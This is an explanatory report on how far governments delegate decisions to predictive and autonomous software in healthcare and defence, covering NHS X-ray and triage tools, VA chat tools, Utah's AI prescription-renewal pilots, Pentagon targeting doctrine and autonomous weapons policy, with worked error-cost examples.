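# Government use of predictive and autonomous decision tools in healthcare and defence: how much to delegate and how delegation goes wrong

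## What governments delegate to predictive and autonomous tools

Public bodies in health and defence use software to estimate things their staff cannot see directly, such as whether a shadow on a lung is cancer or whether a building houses soldiers. Some of this software only gives an estimate, some also proposes what to do next, and some acts on its own output. Hospitals have used risk scores and navies have used guns that fire automatically for decades, but in 2025 and 2026 the United States and the United Kingdom began ordering such tools for whole health systems and armed forces. With each order, a public body must choose how much of the decision-making to hand over. Patients wait if staff keep doing work that a machine does well, but handing over too much means a wrong output can affect a patient or a target before anyone notices the mistake.

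### The same chain in a hospital and a headquarters

England's National Health Service (NHS) takes over 7 million chest X-rays a year. In half of its trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, software now examines the images as a "second pair of eyes" for radiologists, according to the UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*. The software uses the image as data to predict whether it shows signs of disease, and flagging an image amounts to recommending that a radiologist look harder or sooner. The radiologist then decides what the image shows, and the patient gets further tests or an all-clear. Mistakes can be corrected later, when a scan or biopsy confirms or refutes the suspicion or a patient who got the all-clear comes back with a tumour.

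American forces go through much the same steps when they choose what to attack. Drones, satellites and other sources supply data. Software such as the Pentagon's Maven system compares the reports, estimates what a site is and can propose it as a target. A commander approves or refuses, a missile or aircraft strikes, and analysts assess the result. The two cases differ in how mistakes can be corrected. In 2026 a strike hit an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children. A Pentagon investigation followed, but it can only change future strikes.

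### Predictions, recommendations, decisions, actions

American federal law defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" (Harris, 2025, *Key AI Practices Could Help Address Challenges*, Government Accountability Office testimony to Congress). Anyone deciding how much to delegate has to distinguish between the three. A *predictive tool* is software that estimates something unknown about a person, place or event. A *recommendation* proposes an action that a person must still approve. An *automated decision* takes effect without a person approving that case. An *autonomous system*, once activated, selects and carries out actions without further human instruction.

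One model can fill several of these roles. A heart-risk score of 0.8 can be shown alone on a patient's chart, shown with a recommendation to refer the patient to cardiology, or used to book the appointment automatically. The model calculates the score the same way in all three cases, but the organisation delegates a different amount of the decision in each.

The amount delegated also depends on what people do while the tool runs. Under *human approval*, nothing happens until a person agrees. The chest X-ray software works this way, and officially American targeting does too. A Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets", according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

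Under *human monitoring*, the system acts unless a person intervenes. One example in health is the hybrid closed-loop insulin pump, which NHS England began rolling out nationally in 2024. A sensor reads the wearer's glucose and an algorithm adjusts the background dose, but the wearer can override it. In defence the standard example is Phalanx, the US Navy's radar-guided gun. It is decades old and not what officials usually mean by AI, but in automatic mode it finds, selects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles, and the crew can order it to stop.

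With *no human involvement*, nobody approves or monitors the individual case. Israel's Harpy, a small aircraft built around a warhead, circles an area until it detects a radar, then dives onto it without a person having selected that radar. The closest healthcare example is the triage tool in the NHS App, which asks questions based on the patient's earlier answers, then either directs the patient to a service or passes the information to clinicians, according to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*. NHS England does not describe a clinician approving the tool's advice before the patient is directed to a service. The patient can still ignore the advice and phone the surgery, so the tool decides less than one that books or refuses care.

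Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the push to put AI into weapons has exposed that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning. The distinction between human approval and human monitoring matters most at present, because the Pentagon is preparing to move from the first to the second. In April 2026 it approved, without public disclosure, a revision of the doctrine American forces use to choose targets. The drafters wrote that in current practice "a human initiates actions" and envisaged a move to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". They added that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

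Changing a supervisor's job from approving strikes to monitoring them reverses what happens when the supervisor does not respond. If the supervisor is busy, confused or asleep, the strike now goes ahead, whereas under approval it would not have.

Human approval can also provide little control in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the European Union's own institutions, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2017, police in Durham, England, deployed a risk-scoring tool to estimate whether suspects would reoffend. Officers kept the final say but frequently followed the score. Some researchers call this "quasi-automation". Automation bias, the tendency to accept a tool's output when other evidence should prompt doubt, contributes to it. The regulator advises presuming automation wherever staff rely heavily on recommendations,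 and designing oversight as if the system were running alone.

### Three tests of over-delegation

*Over-delegation* means giving a tool more of a decision than is justified by its tested accuracy, the reviewers' ability to catch its errors, or the public body's ability to answer for the result. Exceeding any one of these limits counts as over-delegation.

The number of wrong decisions that take effect depends on both a tool's accuracy and how many of its errors reviewers catch. Suppose a tool handles 10,000 cases and gets 2% of them wrong, which makes 200 errors. If reviewers catch three-quarters of these, 50 wrong decisions take effect. If they catch one in ten, 180 do. In general, this number is N × e × (1 − c), where N is the number of cases, e the tool's error rate and c the *catch rate*, the share of errors that reviewers detect and correct. An agency that has measured e but only guessed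 c therefore does not know how many people its decisions are harming.

A tool's tested accuracy applies only to the version tested and the conditions of the test. A Pentagon rule of January 2026 calls for new AI models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper for the Naval Postgraduate School, found that the armed services routinely take three to six months or longer just to authorise software for their networks. It also found no joint standard for how much test evidence is enough, so one service's certification carries no formal weight with another. A commander could therefore receive a model that is newer than any evidence about how it performs in the commander's own work.

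To pass the second test, reviewers need the authority to correct errors as well as the attention to spot them. When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to alter how the algorithm worked on pupils' results. Reviewers without that power cannot correct any of the errors they spot, so their catch rate is zero.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and pays benefits for former service members, is the clearest example of how an agency can pass one test and fail another. Its clinicians use two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot, mostly to draft clinical notes and summarise care. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) reports that VA leaders compared the tools to search engines and put the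 responsibility on the user. Even on the generous assumption that every clinician reads every draft carefully and fixes the mistakes, the department would pass the second test but fail the third, because the inspectors found that it had no way to tag or trace AI-written notes. If the same kind of mistake harmed several patients, VA could not readily find the pattern.

VA had also classed Ambient AI Scribe, a purpose-built note-taking tool with similar functions, as high-impact, which triggers requirements for testing before deployment and human oversight. The chat tools were not subject to those requirements. The department has since agreed to the inspectors' three recommendations, one of them only "in principle", and has begun work on reporting AI-related events through its patient safety system.

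Military doctrine can hold commanders responsible for errors they have no time to catch. The revised targeting document makes commanders responsible for effects and for obeying the law of war whatever automated tool they use, so on paper someone answers for every strike. But it also predicts that AI will "increase the tempo of operations", which could leave a commander only a few seconds per target.

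### What is in use and on order

VA publishes a yearly list of its AI uses, which grew from 40 in 2023 to 229 in 2024 and 367 in 2025. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, only 138 of the 367 are deployed. Another 21 are in pilots, 136 are still in development or purchase, and VA has dropped the other 72. Air Force Times reports that VA classes 215 of the 367 as high-impact, which may include tools not yet used with patients. One of the dropped tools sorted technical incident reports to find those that might affect patient safety. In 2024 VA had warned that sorting by hand would become less and less feasible as the number of reports grew, according to Nextgov's *VA's latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026).

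The list is a rough guide at best, and some delegation happens without anyone having decided to delegate. Harris reported in September 2025 that VA had still not acted on a 2023 recommendation to fix missing and incorrect entries. The inspectors who examined the chat tools found no way to measure how widely staff use them in clinical care, although one internal forum on AI had nearly 11,000 active users in 90 days.

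The most recent orders in England are larger. The X-ray software will reach every trust by 2029, with £20 million of new money. A further £8.1 million pays for pilots of six other technologies at 13 sites, for conditions including heart failure and stroke. The NHS App's triage tool should reach more than 200,000 patients in its first year and all users of the app by April 2028. NHS England is also giving 505,000 staff access to Copilot and expects to finish by October 2026, according to its *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools*. In *AI and the Public Sector*, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) presents figures collected for the campaigning organisation Open Rights Group, which show over 1,500 AI contracts across the British public sector, worth a reported £3.35 billion. He argues that these systems currently escape meaningful scrutiny.

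The evidence behind the NHS orders is mostly about time. For the X-ray software, the government compares an average of 4 days to analyse a scan with 8 days "for the most complex cases previously", so it compares an average with the hardest cases. A minister then described this as 4 days instead of 8 for anyone waiting. For the triage tool, NHS England cites a trial at one Sussex practice where 29% fewer people queued on the phone. Shorter queues are worth having, but neither figure measures how often the software misses a cancer or sends someone having a heart attack to a pharmacy. *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* (Stan, 2026) reports that health leaders have questioned the evidence for the triage tool. The EDPS recounts that in 2018 England's care regulator raised concerns about an earlier symptom checker from Babylon Health, which had failed to detect serious conditions.

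On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the US Department of Defense (which the administration now calls the Department of War), directed it to become an "AI-first" fighting force. His memo (Department of War, 2026) sets up seven projects. Agent Network is to develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence that ends in a strike). GenAI.mil gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. The other five cover swarms, simulation, turning intelligence into weapons, deterrence and office work.

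Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed test and evaluation and certification among the possible "blockers", and created a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He also ordered measures of deployment speed, usage and mission impact, and future funding will largely depend on them. He ordered benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models but named no measure of how often a tool is wrong. Weeks earlier, Congress had moved somewhat in the opposite direction with a defence act that, as Courtney notes, requires a department-wide framework for assessing AI models. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano interpret the department's rapid adoption of AI as a shift in who holds the authority to decide, and the incentives in the memo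 support that reading.

Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that President Trump told the military and security agencies in June to adopt AI faster. A presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, which requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

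On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would spread autonomous and robotic systems across all the services. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the department will test such systems in realistic exercises and, "when possible, combat". *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will add its own component command.

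A one-year effort, Project Agincourt, is to build the command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained its timetable:

- 4 December 2026: guidance to the forces, and direction to the services on careers in robotics
- 31 December 2026: talks with Congress about the command's buying powers and other authorities
- 7 January 2027: nomination of the first commander
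- 1 October 2027: initial operating capability

The legal basis is less certain than the schedule. Vincent writes that a new combatant command needs statutory authorisation. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* say the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, though the commander needs Senate confirmation, and the special budget and buying powers may need legislation. A Senate committee has drafted a rival version with more limited buying powers and its own authority over operational testing. If Congress does nothing, the project's leaders expect Hegseth to delegate whatever powers he already has.

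### Why governments delegate, and where the sectors differ

Health ministries mostly cite backlogs and money as reasons to adopt these tools. NHS England expects its £10 billion technology programme to yield £41 billion in benefits over a decade, and its trial of Copilot suggested savings of 43 minutes per person per day. In *Building the Future* (2025), the Department of Veterans Affairs commits to "reimagine major workflows using AI and automation". It promises gains in "speed, quality, efficiency and accuracy", as quoted in GovCIO Media's *VA Focuses on High-Impact Use Cases in AI Strategy Update*.

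One argument that these tools improve quality is that they are consistent. A fixed scoring model gives two identical patients the same score, while two tired doctors may not. The argument holds for fixed models but is weak for chat tools, because the VA inspectors observed that their output can vary significantly with the wording of the request.

Defence officials justify delegation by citing the speed of war and the threat from adversaries. Hegseth defended the new autonomous warfare command by saying that war is changing faster than the process that supports it, and he pointed to Ukraine. But MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* quotes him as saying that the lesson from Ukraine was the need for a system "that maximizes the ability to adapt". An army can redesign its drones every week and still have a person approve each strike, so the Ukrainian example supports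 faster procurement much better than less human approval.

The case for dropping human approval also assumes that an enemy's machines will act before a human can. This is plausible for incoming missiles but much less so for a building that has stood in the same place for years. Some targeting experts argue instead that more automation could prevent mistakes, for instance by checking a proposed target against public maps and flagging anomalies for a person to examine. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, whose AI the Pentagon used in its Iran operations, has refused to go as far as fully autonomous weapons. He holds that the technology is not yet reliable enough for them and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

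The same degree of delegation is riskier in defence because mistakes are less likely to be exposed afterwards. A patient who is refused treatment can appeal, as under WISeR, Medicare's 2026 programme of AI-assisted prior authorization (a payer's requirement that it approve a treatment in advance), but people inside a military target have no such recourse. Hospitals usually record what happened to a patient, so an investigator can compare the prediction with the outcome. After a strike, finding out who was in the building may require access to enemy-held ground, and the records are often secret. The rules are also hard to examine, since the latest publicly available targeting doctrine dates from 2018. Enemies also have a strong incentive to disguise what the software is looking for, a problem that does not arise when software is used to detect tumours.

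Government tools are easier to scrutinise in healthcare than in defence, but only if someone keeps records. Inspectors at the US Department of Veterans Affairs could interview staff, read the prompts staff shared and publish the findings, but they could not tell which notes in the files a machine had written.

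## Deciding which decisions to delegate, and how far

The three tests of over-delegation apply to a particular decision, and some decisions suit a machine much better than others. Software can now prescribe acne cream and propose buildings to bomb. Before asking whether software does such a task well enough, a public body can ask five questions about the decision: how serious and how reversible a mistake would be, whether anyone would discover the mistake, how much time there is to decide, whether the decision depends on facts or values, and whether the law requires a person to make it.

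### Five questions about the decision

Two pilot programmes in Utah show how much the seriousness of mistakes can vary within one kind of task. Since October 2026, an app from Nolla Health has prescribed eight acne creams and gels without a doctor writing the prescription. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), and a patient with sore skin can stop using the cream. An older programme, run by Doctronic, renews prescriptions for about 190 medicines, including blood thinners. Alan Smith, a family doctor who heads the state's medical licensing board, points out in KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that blood thinners can become dangerous if the patient has developed a stomach ulcer.

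A missile strike cannot be reversed, but for many other decisions, reversibility depends partly on how quickly an error is corrected. Wrongly refusing a scan does little damage if an appeal succeeds within a week, but if the appeal takes six months, the delay may kill a cancer patient.

Often, only one kind of mistake is likely to be discovered. When Doctronic's software is too cautious, it passes the patient to a doctor, who can see that the caution was unnecessary. When it wrongly renews a prescription, the patient may bleed months later in a hospital that has never heard of Doctronic. For a payer that refuses treatments, the wrong refusals are the ones that stay hidden, because nobody learns whether a refused treatment would have worked. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem with bail in American courts,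 where a judge who jails a defendant never finds out whether that defendant would have come back for trial. An agency in this position cannot work out its tool's error rate from its own files, however many cases it has.

Lack of time is a good reason to delegate when waiting does more harm than the mistakes a person would have caught. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that in September 2026 Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone weapons. His memo concerns how quickly the forces get these weapons and does not change the rules for using them. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and if an authority does not respond within 30 days, the requester must tell the secretary's front office. The principle is sound, because delay does harm that approvers rarely suffer themselves.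 But having to explain every refusal makes it easier to approve requests, even when the evidence is weak.

Whether a building houses soldiers is a question of fact, and software may estimate the answer. How many civilian deaths a commander may accept to destroy it is a question of value. Under the law of war, the commander must judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive for the military advantage. Health payers also face both kinds of question. Software can estimate the chance that a back operation relieves pain, but whether the public should pay for a 20% chance is a question of value. A developer can get software to answer value questions by training it on past decisions, but it will then predict what earlier officials would have chosen. An agency can do better by settling the value question in advance and in public (for example, by agreeing to pay for anything above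 a 30% chance) and using the tool only to estimate the chance.

The law sometimes requires a person to make the judgement. American state and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe. *How Physicians Renew Electronic Prescriptions in Primary Care* explains that in Finland a physician must confirm the need for a medicine from an examination or the patient's records before renewing it. European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions more generally. A hospital manager would first ask whether the law allows a decision to be delegated, since the hospital can't delegate it otherwise. This section asks that question last because governments can lift the restriction, as Utah did for its pilots, and they need to answer the other four questions before they do.

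### Where machines have the best claim

The evidence for delegating factual predictions is old and strong. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared two ways of using information about a person to make predictions, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend on parole. Either an expert weighed the information using his own judgment, or a formula gave each item a fixed weight. In all but one study, the formula did about as well as the expert or better.

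*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald, Lebow and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared experts' predictions with those of formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts were in 6% to 16%. In the rest, accuracy was similar, and the formula is then the better choice because it costs less to run.

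The usual explanation is that a formula applies its weights consistently and experts do not. Grove and colleagues also found that experts did worse relative to formulas when the evidence included an interview, which counts against the view that meeting the patient gives the doctor an advantage.

*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) went further, citing studies in which experts saw the formula's answer, could overrule it, and still did worse than the formula alone. If that held everywhere, human approval would make decisions worse. Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, as he does every week, but a friend knows that he broke his leg this morning. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so the friend should overrule it. Experts who overruled formulas only in such cases would improve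 on them, but in practice they tend to find too many exceptions.

In these comparisons, researchers had plenty of past cases and could check the outcome, conditions that favour a formula. A strike planner does not have verified records of who was inside thousands of buildings. The comparisons also provide little evidence about chat tools, which lack a formula's consistency. Meehl's case therefore supports delegating the estimate on recurring questions whose answers eventually become known, but it gives much less support to letting software act on the estimate.

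Defence against incoming missiles is the best case for delegating the action too. A missile flying at 300 metres a second just above the sea comes over a warship's radar horizon at perhaps 27 kilometres and arrives in about 90 seconds. The Phalanx gun can hit it only in roughly the last kilometre and a half, which leaves about five seconds to fire. Whether the object is a missile is also an unusually easy question of fact, because hardly anything else flies low and fast straight at a warship.

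People perform badly under this kind of pressure. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Crew members had reported that the airliner was descending towards them, although the ship's system had correctly recorded it climbing.

Fast automatic systems also make mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries working largely automatically shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Both times the system misidentified an aircraft as a missile, and the operators had very little time to question the result. The case for delegating for the sake of speed is therefore strongest where no friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby. A crew can check this beforehand and switch on the automatic mode only when there are none. A person then still makes the decision, but earlier and for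 a whole period instead of a single shot.

### An invented example

A simple formula can put the accuracy of the tool, the skill of the reviewer and the price of both on one scale:

Expected cost per case = remaining error rate × loss per error + review cost

The numbers that follow are invented. A health agency decides whether to approve a treatment, and each wrong decision costs $2,000 on average in extra care, appeals and lost work. The last cost column includes the cost of running the tool, if there is one.

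| Who decides | Errors that take effect | Loss from errors | Review cost | Expected cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 6% | $120 | $40 | $160 |
| Tool alone | 9% | $180 | $2 | $182 |
| Tool, with a reviewer who catches a third of its errors | 6% | $120 | $15 | $135 |
| Tool, with a reviewer who catches 5% of its errors | 8.55% | $171 | $15 | $186 |

Using the tool with a reviewer is the cheapest arrangement if the reviewer is good and the most expensive if the reviewer is poor. Both would look the same in a written procedure, because a person approves every case. The reviewer has to catch about 7% of the tool's errors to be worth the extra $13, and about 19% before the tool and reviewer together do better than a person working alone.

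Even the good reviewer just reduces the error rate to 6%, the same as a person working alone, so the only gain is saving $25 of staff time per case.

The ranking also depends on the cost of an error. If an error costs less than about $433, the tool alone is cheapest, because review costs more than it saves. If an error costs $100,000, the tool with the good reviewer costs $6,015 and the person alone costs $6,040. But if that reviewer caught 30% of errors instead of a third, the person alone would be $275 cheaper.

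The formula does not account for the irreversibility of some losses. An average of $2,000 per error could mean that every error costs $2,000, or that 99 in 100 cost nothing and the other one kills a patient. The second case values a life at $200,000, while American regulators commonly use figures above $10 million. Even with a correct value, the formula would allow savings elsewhere to offset a death, and an agency may reasonably refuse that trade.

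The formula also does not account for whether errors occur together. A tool repeats the same mistake across many cases, whereas caseworkers tend to make different ones. If an update makes the software misread one hospital's records, it may wrongly refuse, in a single morning, everyone treated there, while the average error rate for the year hardly changes. Reviewers who see only the information the tool used can make the same mistakes.

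Finally, an average error rate doesn't show who bears the harm. A 9% error rate could consist of 5% for nine-tenths of patients and 45% for the remaining tenth, who might speak another language or have a rare disease. Using the tool alone would then cost $102 per case for the majority and $902 for the minority, compared with $160 when a person decides. An agency that looked only at the total would find the tool slightly worse than its staff and might add a little more review, without seeing that the tool works well for most patients and very badly for some.

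### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah is trying to hand over prescription renewals to AI in stages. In January 2026, its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy announced a 12-month agreement with Doctronic (Deseret News, 2026). The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company as long as Doctronic follows a contract that includes safety and privacy protections (*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026).

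A patient who wants a renewal first proves their identity. The chatbot looks up the old prescription in a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects and changes in health. If it finds no problem, it proposes a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors. The chatbot may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or handle controlled drugs.

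The agreement has three phases. In the first, a doctor must approve every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, the company will check 10% of the software's decisions, and in the third it will check random samples, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In July Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated renewals, but in August it was still in the first phase. In October Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian report on the pilot, still described a doctor approving every renewal.

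The step from the first phase to the second is much larger than it sounds. If doctors check a tenth of the cases and spot every mistake in them, they still catch only 10% of all mistakes, and by then the patient may have taken the drug. The state can use sampling to detect that the tool is getting worse, but sampling protects hardly any patients. Moving on from the first phase is therefore safe only if the software is accurate enough with almost no help from doctors.

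The published evidence is thin but fairly encouraging. In the first five months the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they did not agree, they asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. Agreement rises to 97% if it includes cases where either doctor would have renewed. That figure favours the software, because the second doctor reviewed only cases where the first had not agreed, so the review could only raise the agreement rate. The software did not recommend renewal in the other 28% of cases, and doctors found it overly cautious in 31% of these. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more.

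Agreement is also a weaker measure than accuracy. The doctors judged each case on the information the chatbot had gathered, so if a patient never mentioned an ulcer, doctor and software would probably agree and both be wrong. Smith says he often finds that a patient's history has changed after six months. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's health record from an in-person provider. Comparing renewals with full records would do more to settle the safety question than another five months of agreement rates.

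About three months in, state officials had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. They also had no robust evidence of benefit, because they had scheduled most measurements of it for later phases. An outside team hired to attack the system found possible weaknesses, which the office thinks are unlikely to harm typical users. There was less evidence before the launch. Doctronic claimed that its system matched doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time, and a paper by its own scientists, which had not been independently reviewed, reported that the system's diagnoses matched doctors' in 80% of 500 consultations. Neither figure measures how well the system handles prescription renewals. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that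 Utah should have demanded data on refills before the start, and he is right that it would have been easiest to get then.

The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news, and in the spring 11 members asked the state to halt it. The AI office replied that a doctor reviews every recommendation during the first phase, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. That is a good answer for the first phase, but it doesn't address the later ones. The office has since set up a working group with the board, begun an independent review and removed some medicines from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

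Utah handled Nolla's acne app more carefully. The company met the licensing board before the state approved the pilot, and the board chose the physician who oversees the reviews. A doctor checks prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, reviews those for the next 400 patients weekly after they go out, and then reviews at least 10% of prescriptions each month. If the doctor finds nothing dangerous among the first 100, the true rate of dangerous prescriptions could still be about 3%. That rate is tolerable for a cream that might sting but far too high for blood thinners.

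Two other companies received agreements in October. August AI will renew prescriptions for long-term medicines, much as Doctronic does, and Expect Fitness will draw up exercise plans for pelvic floor problems, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Both need regulators' written approval before they reduce human oversight. This requirement is a useful safeguard, provided the regulators decide beforehand which results would make them refuse.

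### Where the Pentagon draws the line

The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and last publicly revised in January 2023. It permits such weapons and lets the department decide how much human judgment is "appropriate" for each one. It does not require a human in the loop, although people often say it does. Campaigners want the stricter standard of meaningful human control.

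Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some weapons that work under a crew's supervision and defend a ship or base against sudden attack, which is roughly consistent with the argument about missiles. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

The directive governs weapons, so it largely doesn't cover software such as Maven, which proposes targets to a person, although a wrong proposal can kill as many people as a wrong shot. The main guidance for such software is the targeting doctrine, whose April 2026 revision envisages AI starting actions while people monitor. The doctrine warns of "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and an appendix says that automation does not replace human thinking. It also says that AI-enhanced decisions require "unambiguous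 ethical guidelines" but, NDTV reports, contains none. It therefore points commanders towards more delegation without telling them how far to go.

When Bloomberg asked about the revision, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, announced a network of AI agents for battle management the same day and promised to keep human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision.

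These assurances may well be true, and they are compatible with the doctrine because they describe the present, while the passage on monitoring is about the future. A commander who switches on a system and can switch it off is also, in a sense, in charge of decisions he never sees. Better evidence of control would be how much time people have to consider each target and how many of the software's wrong proposals they catch.

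President Trump's June memorandum allowed 90 days for updating this policy, and that deadline passed in September. It is unclear whether the department has finished the revision. The department could do so without telling the public, as it did with the doctrine, but it would have to tell Congress, because the 2024 defence act requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. Tan wants the department to update the directive's definitions without overhauling them. The definitions matter because a weapon that falls outside the definition of "autonomous" can skip the senior review.

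Congress could write its own limits on military AI into the annual defence bill for 2027. Allison McManus's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published by the Center for American Progress in October, urges it to include "robust guardrails". Her case is strong, because a limit meant to outlast the current leadership has to be in law. A secretary can rewrite a directive, and Hegseth's new waiver board can set one aside.

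### What states have agreed

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2023 they gave a group of government experts until 2026 to work out the elements of a possible agreement. The group works by consensus, so one military power can block any text. The General Assembly can act by majority, but its resolutions are not binding. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the Assembly for further talks and three, including Russia, voted against. Secretary-General António Guterres, who calls lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant", had asked for a binding treaty by 2026.

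Current proposals are narrower than a general ban. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and restricting the rest by type of target, place and duration. The Phalanx ship-defence gun would be allowed, since it fires at missiles, around one ship, for as long as the crew leaves it on. Opponents of a treaty reply that the existing law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks by any means. Verification is a harder problem, because a software setting can determine whether a drone waits for approval or attacks on its own, and an inspector cannot tell which by looking at the drone.

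In November 2024 US President Biden and Chinese President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is about the easiest case to decide using the five questions, because a mistake would be catastrophic and irreversible. The decision is also rare, and each country already reserves it for its leadership, so neither had to give up anything it was using.

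The second statement covers more and is much vaguer. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described their agreement in a television interview the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions from the interview, one that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and another that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

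Neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The declaration that Trump and Xi released with Vladimir Putin at the same summit was no firmer. It promised talks on nuclear risks but set no date, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

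How much the two governments could delegate to software without breaking their word depends on which of Bessent's versions they meant. Under the first, a person would have a part in each strike, though perhaps only by watching. Under the second, a general could order an air campaign and leave software to choose and attack every target.

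## Choosing what the tool predicts and where to set the threshold

A public body that uses software to estimate a fact must specify which fact. Developers train a predictive tool on a *label*, the recorded outcome of each past case, such as a hospital bill or a cause of death. Records often omit what matters most, so the label is usually a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in its place. A tool can predict a proxy very accurately and still pick the wrong people. The body must also choose a *threshold*, the score above which the tool flags a case or acts on it. Both choices determine who gets help, so the body should not leave them to the developer, even though they look technical.

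### When cost stood in for need

Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra nursing and easier appointments. Places are scarce, so they use commercial software to pick patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared one widely used product's scores with patients' medical records. The data covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white at a large teaching hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone with a score in the top 3% for its programme.

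The software used past insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost. It did not use race, and its cost predictions were about as good for Black patients as for white ones. But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, with about 26% more chronic conditions at the top-3% cutoff. Because access to care was unequal, the health system spent roughly $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on an equally ill white patient. Black patients therefore had to be sicker for their predicted cost to reach the cutoff.

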